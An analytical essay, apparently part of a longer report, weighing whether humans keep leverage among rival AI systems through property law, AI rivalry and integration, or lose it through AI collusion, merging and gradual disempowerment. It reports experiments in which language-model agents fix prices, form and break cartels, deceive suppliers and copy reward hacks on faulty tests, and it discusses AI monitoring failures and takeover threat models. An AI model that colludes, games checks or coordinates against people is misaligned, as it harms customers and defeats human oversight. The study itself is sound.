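In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, the economist Robin Hanson expects law to protect people even if they have little work to offer. He compares them to retirees. Today's workers could agree to rob everyone who has stopped working, but they don't. Organising the robbery would take effort, and the victims would have to be rich enough to make it worthwhile. One robbery would also make a second easier to organise, and everyone would have to worry about being the next victim. Retirees also have relatives, friends and business partners throughout society, who might warn them, fight back or propose a different victim.

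For this reason Hanson cares less about whether AI systems share human values than about whether they obey a law that also covers people. Someone choosing a country to retire to might likewise care more about whether its citizens will respect a newcomer's savings than about their opinions. If AI systems need property law to deal with one another, people under the same law could live on their investments in a much richer economy. They would not need to be useful, as they would in Salib and Goldstein's argument, but they would need to own something when their work lost its value.

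Hanson stresses that humans and AI systems should not live apart. In a 1994 essay on "uploads", software copies of human minds, he noted that violence is more common between separate groups, such as neighbouring nations or masters and slaves. He wanted uploads to live and work among ordinary people and to borrow and trade through the same institutions, and he warned against treating them as property or taxing them especially heavily. AI systems would also have to become powerful gradually and respect the law at each step.

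Retirees are a favourable example, however, because workers have parents, expect to grow old themselves and share a country with pensioners who vote. An AI might have none of these reasons to spare people, so the safety of retirees doesn't show how well law would work alone. One of Hanson's readers objected that attempts to exterminate whole groups have been far from rare in the past 200 years. Hanson's point about separation explains some of those cases, but it may also apply to people and AI systems. Society contains many overlapping groups, and someone who robbed short people might rob blond people next. The division between people and AI systems may be sharp enough that robbing people wouldn't make any AI fear for itself.

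### The fear of being next

Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that this fear is the main reason AI systems would leave people alone. The AI systems in this argument have goals that persist across tasks, and the law lets them earn wages and own land, shares or anything else a person can own. People might not work, and live on rents and dividends instead. Assadi told Filan that this is the main difference from Salib and Goldstein, whose argument requires AI systems to keep hiring people.

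Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't seize everything in Alaska, worth roughly a trillion dollars, and share it out. Together they could change the constitution to allow it, and Alaska could not defeat them in a war. But people elsewhere would realise their own state might be next, and would have less reason to work, save or invest. Assadi cites war communism, the Bolshevik policy of confiscating nearly all of Russia's land and factories after 1917. Industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%.

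The Russian figures are weaker evidence than they look, because a civil war was also destroying the country and the Bolsheviks took property from people who were running farms and factories. Taking property only from idle owners might do much less economic damage. Governments have also confiscated property selectively without wrecking their economies. During the First World War, the United States seized Bayer's American business and sold it, while American companies went on trading and investing.

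Filan made a similar objection. Property rights encourage useful work, but in Assadi's future humans do no useful work, so AI systems could deny property rights to those who produce nothing and protect everyone else. Assadi answered with three generations of AI, A, B and C, with A the least capable. The A systems still work, but they can see that newer systems will replace them, and by then they will have savings. If the other systems have already robbed humans for being useless, the A systems will have no defence when they become useless too.

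This is a good answer if the robbers choose their victims by usefulness, but a poor one if they choose them for being human, because an obsolete AI would still be an AI. The A systems would then have to believe that a rule against robbing any AI was less secure than a rule against robbing anyone.

People's treatment of animals is some evidence of how far such a fear can restrain the strong. Filan pointed out that pigs don't want to die, yet people kill them without worrying that AI systems might one day do the same to people. Assadi replied that pigs don't observe any rule against killing. Assadi added that most people have never considered how a more powerful successor might treat them, whereas every AI would know that newer ones were coming. But people who work on AI risk have considered it, and Filan's impression is that most of them still eat meat. Assadi, a former vegetarian, said the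 argument might be a reason to become one again.

### Systems that will never be obsolete

Some AI systems might have no reason to fear replacement if progress reaches a physical limit or engineers keep upgrading the same systems. Assadi asked why people couldn't have upgrades too. Filan thought this would be harder, since engineers can design an AI to be easy to improve, while the brain did not evolve to be.

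Even an AI system that doesn't fear being robbed might respect human property because it needs the work of systems that do. Filan and Assadi discussed an economy in which the best AI systems do 60% of the work, weaker ones do 40% and people do none. If the best systems robbed people, the weaker ones might expect to be robbed next and go on strike or demand higher wages. Filan replied that the best systems could seize the weaker ones' computers and run more copies of themselves. Assadi thought the weaker systems might destroy the computers first. Some jobs are also so simple that a small, cheap AI will always suit them best, so the best systems would just have to build new small ones to replace those they had robbed.

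In this example, the weaker AI systems have the leverage, and people benefit without doing anything. People's safety then depends on whether the weaker systems think their own fate is tied to people's. The strongest systems would have a strong incentive to persuade them that it isn't, and could offer them a share of any property taken from people.

Filan also worried that respect for property might be hard to restore after a single breach. Suppose each AI has a 0.5% chance of deciding to rob people, even if doing so would be a mistake. With 200 such AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one tries is about 63%. After the first robbery, the other AIs would have less reason to hold back. Assadi hoped the others would police one another to protect the whole system, which they could do only if the offender was weaker than the rest combined.

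It is also unclear why a company would spend a fortune creating an AI that could keep its wages. In AXRP's episode *44* (2025), Filan asked Salib whether AI rights were secretly a proposal to pause AI development. Assadi thinks companies would train their systems to hand over the money willingly, which would give them a commercial reason to work on alignment. Companies that could not do this would have less reason to build the systems, so the policy would act as a pause only where alignment was hard. Filan objected that a company able to build such a generous AI could also build one that left people alone. Assadi expects the first systems to be easy to align but their successors' values to drift, and wants people's property to be secure before that happens.

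### Tasmania and the Cherokee

More powerful societies have sometimes taken nearly everything from weaker ones. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from the Australian mainland about 12,000 years ago, and its small population had no contact with the rest of the world until Europeans came. British settlers took the land, fought the Tasmanians in scattered clashes, and then removed the few survivors to a small island, where many died.

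Assadi regards this as the historical case closest to what people fear from AI, but gives two reasons why it might not be repeated. The technological gap was enormous from the start, and the Tasmanians and the British had never shared a system of property. Filan said the gap between people and AI would presumably become that large eventually. Assadi agreed, but said that by then people and AI would have shared a system of property for a very long time.

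Assadi adds that conquerors seldom take everything. Members of the Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility, and an adviser persuaded the Mongols to tax the Chinese instead of killing them and turning their fields into pasture. But these examples fit Salib and Goldstein's argument better than Assadi's. The Mongols spared Chinese farmers for the tax revenue, and the Spanish kept local rulers because those rulers made Mexico easier to govern, so neither case shows that conquerors will spare people who have nothing to offer.

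The Cherokee are a harder case for Assadi than the Tasmanians. They adopted modern farming and a government similar to the American one, and had agreements with the United States. Settlers moved onto their land anyway, and President Andrew Jackson abandoned the agreements. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but the Cherokee still lost their land. Assadi calls Jackson's policy irrational because it taught tribes further west not to trust the United States. Perhaps it was, but the United States kept the land, and white landowners didn't conclude that their own farms would be next, because they could see a clear distinction between themselves and the Cherokee.

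Assadi roughly estimates that the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction or enslavement would be 5 to 10% if AI systems had property rights, and perhaps twice as high if they didn't. Much of the remaining risk comes from one AI, or a closely coordinated group, that outgrows the rest of the economy so quickly that it doesn't need anybody else. Assadi also expects AI systems to own most property eventually, and some people to lose theirs in wars and revolutions, as people do now.

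### A city owned by mice

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think a single dominant AI is likely enough to make any plan that relies on several AIs doubtful. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they expect that even if many AI systems did need property law among themselves, those systems would leave people out of it. A farmer who takes eggs from a hen doesn't get a reputation as a thief, and nobody refuses to do business with him. AI systems could likewise respect one another's property and take people's without contradiction.

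This directly challenges Assadi's argument, because it removes the fear of being next. The challenge would be even stronger if AI systems could inspect one another's minds, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, because they would not have to judge each other's honesty by how they treated people.

Yudkowsky and Soares then imagine a city whose laws give ordinary mice most of the property and the final say on all big decisions. The mice vote by running across a board marked with the options, and the human residents must obey the result. Nobody can predict when this arrangement will end or what will replace it, but the human residents will almost certainly end up with nearly all the power. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a world where people legally own most things and AI systems do all the work would be just as unstable.

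The mouse example is more extreme than it needs to be. Mice don't know that they own anything, and they can't complain, hire a lawyer or lend money to one resident who would lose it if another robbed the mice. People could do all of these things. If people and AI systems held shares in the same companies and owed each other money, cancelling every human claim would also hurt many AI creditors and business partners. Hanson's advice about integration therefore matters to Assadi's argument, because integration could make robbing people harmful even to an AI that was sure it would never be robbed itself.

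A rich child whose guardians manage the estate may be a closer comparison. The child cannot run the business or outwit the guardians, and adds nothing to the profits. Many such children still inherit, because a guardian who steals from one must answer to a court that gains nothing from the theft. People who owned most of a world run by AI systems would need a court like that. If the judges and police were AI systems, they might gain from siding against people.

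## The case that rival AI systems would deal with one another and leave humans out

Yudkowsky and Soares expect autonomous AI systems to side with one another against people once the systems are clever enough to matter, even if they start out as enemies. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, another page of their online supplement, compares people to a few children who nominally govern a city of sociopaths. The sociopaths belong to warring factions, and the children benefit from the fighting. The children use their chest of treasure to reward any sociopath who informs on a plot, but they would probably lose power once the sociopaths could take the chest.

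The comparison leaves room for payments to informers to work for a while. The dispute is about how long.

Yudkowsky and Soares also think informers would be least reliable when people most needed them. Many plans for AI safety have AI systems help people build a superintelligence that reliably serves human interests. If this succeeded, the misaligned systems that had helped would never get another chance at the resources of the universe. In the comparison, the children ask the sociopaths to complete a ritual that will make the children rulers forever and leave the sociopaths a pittance. The sociopaths would look harder for a way to work together as the ritual neared completion. A system that had honestly reported many small frauds might therefore still keep quiet about a plot that would decide who ruled.

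They add that using more AI systems to monitor one another creates more ways to fail. A monitor has to be clever enough to understand the other system's tricks, but not so clever that people must also worry about it. In their view, people who cannot get good work out of one AI are unlikely to get it by adding others.

Involving more people sometimes produces good behaviour. Some banks, for example, require two employees to open a vault. This works because a dishonest employee can't be sure that the other is dishonest too, and the police would pursue them both. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to have much less trouble trusting one another.

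### How much trust a pact needs

To see why trust matters so much, suppose two autonomous systems each control 40% of the world's resources and people control the other 20%. If the systems split people's share evenly, each ends up with 50%.

One system could instead join people against the other. Suppose each system holds 40% of resources and people ask only to keep their 20%. Suppose also that the chance of winning is proportional to resources and that the losing system loses everything. The alliance has a 60% chance of winning, which would leave the system that joined people with 80%, so it can expect 48% on average. If the war destroyed a quarter of that 80%, it could expect only 36%, less than the 40% it already has.

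The pact looks better in both cases, but only if the partner can be trusted. If a betrayed system loses everything, a pact that holds with probability q is worth 50% × q. For the pact to beat a damage-free war alongside people, q must be above 96%. To beat leaving everything as it is, q must be above 80%. Two systems that trust each other less than that would do better to leave people alone than to make the pact.

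### Agreements that people could not join

In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe how autonomous systems might reach a high level of trust. Two systems might examine each other's program and internal workings to see whether the other intended to keep its word. If these were too complicated to understand, the systems could redesign themselves to be easier to check. This would take a lot of work, but a reliable guarantee would make many otherwise risky deals possible.

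Two rival AIs might also build a successor together, each supervising the work so that both could trust it to represent their joint interests. They could then hand over their resources to it. People could not safely join, because they could neither design a trustworthy mind themselves nor tell an honest proposal from one that would cheat them. Thane Ruthenis, who opposed all deals with superintelligences, argued that if people could check whether an AI shared their values, they could build one that did and would not need to play misaligned systems off against each other.

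Wei Dai, a computer engineer, had suggested a more complete union years earlier. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) first compares two ways for companies to cooperate. If they trade, they have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to keep managers and staff working for the company instead of for themselves. Dai thought merging might be much more attractive to AI systems, which could create a third AI to pursue a combination of their goals.

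For the two systems that want digits of pi and medical cures, the combined goal might be

U = w × U<sub>pi</sub> + (1 − w) × U<sub>cures</sub>

Here each U measures how well the world satisfies one goal, and w is a weight between 0 and 1 that the systems agree on. The stronger system could demand a larger weight for its own goal. People's welfare does not appear in the formula unless one of the original systems valued it or people had enough bargaining power to insist on it.

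Merging could also solve a problem that ordinary treaties can't. In an example from the discussion of a later post by Dai, country A has a 90% chance of conquering country B, and a war would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die and giving A the victory on nine of the ten numbers. But if A lost the roll, it could attack anyway, which would raise B's overall chance of being conquered from 90% to 99%, so B should refuse to roll. If both countries had already handed over their armies to a successor they both trusted, A would have no army to attack with.

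Dai concluded that AI systems that can merge would not need the shared law that Hanson relies on to protect people. Dai also argued that an AI that lets people shut it down or change its goals could hardly merge with one that doesn't. Keeping an AI under human control might therefore put it at a disadvantage against systems that are free to merge.

Merging may not be necessary. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai points out that copies of a single AI, which would already share a goal such as obedience to one person, could profitably run much larger parts of the economy than any company does now. That would remove rivals before anyone had to negotiate with them.

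Hanson found it implausible that AI systems would be vastly better than people at coordinating, and noted that even parties with identical values can coordinate badly. Other readers of Dai's post doubted that the systems could merge at all. Today's AI models have no separate statement of their goals for a partner to read, and whatever goals they have may be spread through a neural network. An AI might show a partner only the code that would win its trust. The ease of copying that worried Brin could also make it hard for AI systems to hold one another to their promises.

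If one goal is much easier to advance than the other, a successor that maximises a weighted sum of the two might devote all its resources to the easier goal and leave the other partner with nothing. The partners would have to foresee this and bargain over more than the relative weight of their goals.

Dai replied that the systems would only need to isolate the parts of their networks that encode their goals. Engineers can also try out far more kinds of mind than evolution has, and competition would reward those that cooperate well. This is a reason to expect AI systems to coordinate better than people eventually, but it gives little indication of when. One critic of the merging argument expects this ability to improve gradually, so that people hand over control of the world while AI systems are only modestly better at coordinating than people. Another reader replied that gradual improvement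 could still end with the systems acting as one. Both could be right, in which case there would be a period when rival systems could not fully trust one another.

### Ruthenis's tribe

Ruthenis finds it plausible that AI systems could inspect one another's minds and merge, but thinks the argument doesn't need this. Powerful enemies often gang up on the weak through ordinary diplomacy, because they communicate more easily with each other than with their victims.

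Ruthenis asks the reader to imagine belonging to a pre-industrial tribe. Two industrial nations that hate each other both want the tribe's land, which the tribe member knows better than either of them. This looks like a chance to play kingmaker, so the tribe member offers to help one nation trap the other in return for protection and a share of the prosperity.

The tribe's offer is sensible, and the nation considers it seriously. But the nation's envoys meet the enemy much more often than they meet the tribe. In one meeting they gain a small advantage by hinting that the tribe dislikes the enemy. The enemy becomes suspicious and prepares for a trap, which makes the tribe's offer worth less. After several exchanges like this, the enemy knows about the plan and makes a counter-offer that the tribe could not match. The two nations then divide the territory between them, though they still hate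 each other.

None of the parties has to be loyal or unusually trustworthy for this to happen. Each extra meeting gives those who attend another chance to protect their interests, and the tribe seldom attends. AI systems that negotiated in seconds could hold thousands of such meetings while a human committee was still discussing its first offer.

Ruthenis's argument weakens the bargaining position of people who sell secrets, including evidence against other systems, more than that of people who control something both sides need. A plan for an ambush loses its value when the enemy hears of it. If people offered electricity instead, a rival that learned of the deal could bid for the electricity too, which would raise the price.

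Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, raised a different objection with Yudkowsky. He said that prosecutors and defence lawyers share a jargon and deal with one another far more than with the public, yet the legal system mostly works. Yudkowsky replied that lawyers could not casually exterminate everyone else. D'Angelo thought they wouldn't want to even if they could, because it would make them worse off and go against their values. Yudkowsky agreed that this was true of many lawyers, but said the unsolved problem is how to build an AI of which it is also true.

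Another of Ruthenis's readers, writing from an engineer's point of view, thought people could design AI systems to have little opportunity to form alliances. Most software receives a small request containing only the information it needs, answers it and forgets it. A superintelligence used this way might assess a patient's treatment and, milliseconds later, the strength of a building, without knowing who had asked or remembering the patient. This may suit many jobs, but a company that wants an AI to run a business for a year has to let it remember what it is doing and deal with outsiders.

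### A coalition around human interests

A commenter accused Ruthenis of attacking a straw man by assuming that all the systems were completely misaligned, which the commenter thought quite unlikely. If some systems partly shared human goals, human interests would be what they had in common. Those interests would serve as a Schelling point, an obvious choice on which parties can converge without discussing it first. The completely misaligned systems would have random and conflicting goals, and might form an opposing coalition only out of necessity.

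The commenter compared this to the Second World War. The Allies shared a commitment to democracy, while Germany and Japan worked together out of necessity and would probably have fought each other if they had won. Ruthenis answered that plenty of people hope to control completely misaligned systems by setting them against one another, but accepted that this was not the strongest argument of its kind. The two also disagreed about what rival European empires had done to their Native American allies.

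The wartime comparison doesn't support the commenter very well. The Soviet Union helped win the war without being a democracy and, as the commenter noted, fell out with the West immediately afterwards, so a country didn't need shared values to join the winning side, and shared values don't fully describe that side.

The main idea is still a serious challenge to Ruthenis. It gives some AI systems a reason to protect people that might hold even if a rival made them a better offer. The inspection methods that Yudkowsky and Soares fear could also help such a coalition check whether a newcomer really cared about people. But this protection would depend on the systems' values rather than on people's leverage over them.

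Mohseni's distinction between resources and control applies here too, since systems that only partly shared human goals might keep people comfortable without giving them a say.

### Firms that stop competing on price

Although nobody can yet test what superintelligences would do, researchers can test whether current AI models keep competing when doing so helps people but lowers the models' own scores.

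Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two AI agents set prices for two competing firms over 300 rounds. In each round an agent saw up to 100 rounds of past prices, its own sales and profits, and the plans it had written for itself the round before. The agents could not send each other messages, and nobody told them that their competitor was a computer. Their instructions made long-run profit the top priority and did not mention collusion. The main experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4 and consisted of 21 runs with each of two sets of instructions.

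Each unit cost 1 to make. Under the experiment's demand formula, competing firms that each set the best price for a single round would charge about 1.47 and earn about 22 each. One owner of both firms would charge about 1.93 and earn about 34 from each. The agents charged more than the competitive price under both sets of instructions. The set that stressed profit again led to higher prices than the set that mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, and to profits close to a monopolist's.

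Fear of retaliation can keep prices high without any agreement. If one firm stayed at 1.93, the other could cut its price to about 1.66 and earn 41 in that round instead of 34. But if the cut started a price war that brought both firms down to the competitive price, the firm that made it would earn only 22 a round until the war ended. To test whether this fear affected the agents, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the simulation continue. The agent then set substantially higher prices.

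Older pricing algorithms could also learn to keep prices high, but the follow-up paper *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that they often needed long training and that competitors might be able to exploit them. Language models need no special training for each market. In an August 2026 version of their paper, Fish and colleagues report that the pattern also holds for the much newer GPT-5.2, for firms that use different pricing agents, and in auctions.

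AI products can therefore stop competing without making a deal or even communicating. Customers would pay about 30% more at the monopoly price than under competition. But the extra profit goes to the firms' human owners, and human managers also avoid competing on price. Fish and colleagues cite research in which managers with stronger cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while those with weaker skills preferred to undercut competitors. The customers in the AI experiment were also represented by a formula, so they could not boycott a firm or reward one for exposing the other. The result doesn't show how the agents would have responded to an offer from customers.

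Models also openly propose price-fixing when they can talk to one another. In the auctions that *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes, DeepSeek's R1 suggested a minimum price of $70 to protect profits, and OpenAI's o4-mini suggested that every seller ask for $102 to push the price up.

### Cartels of vending machines

Rival models have much more freedom in *Vending-Bench 2*, a test by the San Francisco start-up Andon Labs. A model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, starting with $500, and its score is its final bank balance. In the "Arena" version, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

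In February 2026, according to Futurism, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel in the Arena, and the price of bottled water rose to $3. Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models, reports that Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its competitors. These were an earlier Claude model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Because the cartel included models from three companies, it is better evidence about rivals than an experiment on copies of one model.

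Later models varied in how much they colluded. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined cartels in May, though less than its predecessors had. The company's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that in June, Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three competing models to start price collusion in the Arena. It also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. In one case it planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices, which is closer to controlling a rival than to cooperating with one.

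The cartels did not always last. In July, Claude Opus 5 competed with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) explains that the models emailed one another under pseudonyms, and TechFeed adds that they knew their competitors were AI but not which models. All three were buying drinks for $1.50. According to a TechCrunch report that Reece (2026) quotes, Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 when the others agreed.

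Opus 5 was even less reliable, breaking 11 truces across all the runs, compared with two by Sol and one by Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. At one point it noted that price-fixing might violate American competition law, but it later moved towards similar schemes.

These models were quick to approach one another and to cheat. They had no way to inspect one another's intentions, and nobody would enforce a price agreement for them. Pacts between AI systems are least reliable under those conditions, and an outsider has the best chance of winning one of them over with a better offer. The results support Davidson's doubts about how far conspirators can trust each other as much as they support Yudkowsky and Soares. They don't show what would happen if the systems had a reliable way to check promises.

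The instructions probably affected the models' behavior too. *Andon Labs*, a reference page about the company, reports that the instructions for one of these tests included a warning that only the most profitable agents would survive the year. That threat gives a model a strong incentive both to join a cartel and to betray it.

The most recent of these Arena tests, described in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026), consisted of four games between new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. This time none of the models colluded, though all three deceived their suppliers. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games and finished with an average of $10,530, while the other two made about $8,000 each. Four games are too few to show that the tendency to collude has gone, but they do show that capable models don't always collude when they compete.

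### AI buyers and AI sellers

People could also lose out without collusion if AI systems preferred to deal with one another. In *AI–AI bias* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues gave language models a choice between comparable items, one described by a person and the other by a language model. The choices stood in for decisions that companies may soon hand over to AI, such as which goods to buy or which academic papers to accept. On average, the models chose the item with the AI-written description more often than human judges did.

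The comparison with human judges matters because the AI-written descriptions might be better. If people had chosen the same items as often as the models did, quality would have been enough to explain the result. The difference suggests that something about the text makes models in particular more likely to choose it.

Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, points out that nothing told the models who had written each description, so they may have been responding to style rather than recognising a fellow AI and taking its side. Labelling the descriptions could help separate the two explanations. If a model favoured whichever text was labelled as AI-written, even when a person had written it, style could not be the reason.

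What people could do about this bias depends on its cause. If models favour a certain style, a shopkeeper could stay in business by paying for a chatbot to write offers. Laurito and colleagues accordingly warn of a bias in favour of both AI agents and people who use AI, at the expense of people who don't. If the models instead favoured sellers because they were AIs, AI-written offers would not help a human seller for long.

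Neither explanation involves an agreement to exclude people, and the models had nothing to gain from their choices. But an unintended preference could still weaken people's position. Human kingmakers have to persuade AI systems to take their offers seriously, and they might be competing with an AI whose offers sound better to those systems.

### Cheating that spreads

Other experiments test whether AI agents that see others break a rule will report it or copy it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the tests used to check their answers was faulty, so correct code would fail it. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or dishonestly by writing code just to satisfy the faulty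 test, which the instructions forbade.

Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams whose members could read what the others had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A further experiment with three OpenAI models varied the number of accepted cheats that an agent could see:

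| Model | Cheated after seeing none | After seeing one | After seeing three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Accepting a cheat made cheating look permitted, but rejecting one didn't stop agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat. Many may simply have learned how to pass a test that honest code always failed.

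Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking may depend on the task. Such differences matter more than the average across models to people who hope to find an honest AI among several.

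Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network had orders to cheat. One round after it cheated, 11% of the others were cheating, and three rounds later 30% were. Among agents with a cheating neighbour the figure was 44%, compared with 2% among the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, only 12% were cheating by the end. On a second problem all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule, so the cheating did not always last.

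Warnings also worked well in small teams if they came before the system had approved the cheat. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But in another, 82% cheated after a warning when the record labeled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when there was no label. An honest AI's complaint may therefore have little effect on other AI systems if people keep rewarding the conduct.

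The agents in these networks were all copies of one model, and those in the teams were colleagues with no conflicting goals. None of them had a reason to compete, so the experiments can't show whether rivals would stop competing. The agents also gained nothing at people's expense beyond passing a test. The experiments do show that copies of a model can behave very differently depending on what they have seen, and that bad conduct can spread among them without anyone planning it, so a conspiracy might grow without secret negotiations.

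Real cases point in both directions. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* found no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the misconduct that spread among OpenAI's agents in a 2026 incident, perhaps because those that came across it were already looking for ways to cheat. Google DeepMind had a different experience with 100 agents working on mathematical proofs. About 14% cheated, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. Fake proofs spread through a shared library, and the group "solved" its last 34 problems in 27 minutes.

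But about 24% of the DeepMind agents acted as whistleblowers, tbreak reports. They checked the fake proofs, warned the others, filed complaints and proposed stricter checks, though nobody had offered them a reward. They failed to stop the cheating because they had no way to enforce the rules.

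## The case that human leverage fades as AI replaces workers, customers and citizens

People can be kingmakers only while at least one contender would lose something without them. Rival AI systems could end that position by making a deal with one another, but it could also end without a deal. Companies and governments could replace people with AI one role at a time, each time for sensible reasons, until nobody would lose much by ignoring people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence this way. The argument is mainly about the AI that companies sell and the agents that act for owners, and it doesn't require any system to plot against anyone.

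### How institutions come to need people less

States and economies have always needed people, even when they treated them badly. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and a company needs staff and customers. Even a religion needs people to pass it on, so beliefs that quickly ruined their followers have tended to die out. Kulveit and colleagues think such institutions serve people largely because they depend on them.

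People exercise explicit control over an institution through deliberate choices, such as how to vote or what to buy. They also have implicit control because they take part in it. An order to fire on a crowd, for example, works only if soldiers obey it. Usually nobody has to refuse, because leaders can guess what their subordinates would put up with and avoid giving orders that go further. If drones replace the soldiers, leaders no longer have to consider whether soldiers would obey, even though the constitution hasn't changed.

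Competition makes it hard to avoid replacing people with AI. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) imagine an AI system that works 20% faster and 10% better than any junior employee and costs $10,000 a year. A manager who likes the junior staff could keep them, but competitors that let theirs go would have lower costs. Governments and armies face similar pressure from their rivals.

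The kingmaker idea relies on rivalry between AI systems, but that rivalry also pushes each contender to stop depending on people. Human technicians may be slow, expensive or loyal to the other side, and the closer the contest, the more reason each contender has to build robots to replace them.

The loss of influence can be relative or absolute. Suppose people receive $60 trillion of a $100 trillion world economy, and later $100 trillion of a $1,000 trillion one. They are richer, but their share has fallen from 60% to 10%, and AI-run organisations can outbid them for most of what the economy produces. This is relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if people can no longer meet their basic needs, perhaps because data centres and solar farms have made land and energy unaffordable.

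People can lose the power to decide which AI system wins even as their own strength grows, if the systems grow faster. Suppose the two systems with strengths of 10 and 9 both grow tenfold, while the strength that people can add only doubles, from 2 to 4. Human support would have put the weaker system ahead by 11 to 10 before this growth, but afterward that system would still trail by 94 to 100.

Culture can move in the same direction. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that human workers will compete first with teams of people and AI assistants, and only later with autonomous agents. If the teams win because they are faster, and their members have begun to replace their own judgements with the assistant's, important work could drift away from human values while people are still doing it.

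This loss of leverage need not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls disempowerment permanent only when people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. People who left most decisions to AI but could still take them back would be dependent but not permanently disempowered. Formal authority is a poor guide to which situation people are in, because they could keep it after losing the means to use it.

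### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine are more concerned with what powerful people would do once they stopped needing everyone else. They expect large companies to automate office work from the bottom up, first hiring fewer graduates, then none, then using a recession as an opportunity to dismiss junior staff, and eventually replacing managers too. At the end of this process, which they call pyramid replacement, a few companies might have no human employees.

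A government funded by taxes on its people's work has good reason to build schools, roads and honest courts, since productive citizens pay more tax. One funded by oil needs only enough of these to export its oil. Economists and political scientists call the slow growth and high poverty of many resource-rich countries the "resource curse". Drago and Laine fear an "intelligence curse", in which AI gives every powerful government and company an income that doesn't depend on ordinary people.

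Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, set out a formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most a government can raise by taxing work. Let L be labour's share of national income, and let ε measure how far taxable work shrinks as tax rates rise. The largest possible revenue, as a share of the economy, is

L / (1 + ε × L)

If ε is 0.5 and labour's share is 53%, the government can raise up to about 42% of national income by taxing work. If labour's share falls to 20%, the maximum is 18%, and if it falls to 5%, the maximum is just under 5%. The government could tax AI instead, for example through the charge on the use of AI models that Irwin and colleagues propose. That might replace the lost revenue, but ministers would then have more reason to please AI companies than voters. Irwin and colleagues therefore want such taxes in place before governments lose interest in their citizens.

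Public accounts could show whether this is happening. According to Drago and Laine, taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022. Oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If the share supplied by AI companies in ordinary rich countries rose toward these levels, the curse would have begun.

They expect AI to be worse than oil in two respects. Oil states still need people to run the wells, the ministries and the army, whereas AI and robots could do all of that work. Oil also runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop the rest of the economy. People will always prefer some human services, such as human teachers for their children, but that doesn't help much because somebody has to pay for them.

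An incentive to neglect people may not lead to neglect. Drago and Laine accept that habits and institutions can resist incentives for a long time, but argue that incentives eventually shape societies. Their example is the shift from bronze to iron weapons. Bronze was so scarce that only a small warrior elite could have weapons made from it. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole populations, and power and wealth became more evenly spread. The example supports a link between military usefulness and influence, but the shift took centuries and is weak evidence of how fast a modern democracy would change.

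### Who would keep their influence

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson doubts that everybody would lose out. He accepts that people will stop earning wages but points out that some will own the companies and the chips. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners, who can have AI invest it for them. If AI systems do earn wages, competition from new copies might drive those wages down to the cost of running a computer, and governments could tax the rest at more than 50%. People with most of the money would also have the most say over culture, because they would be its paying audience.

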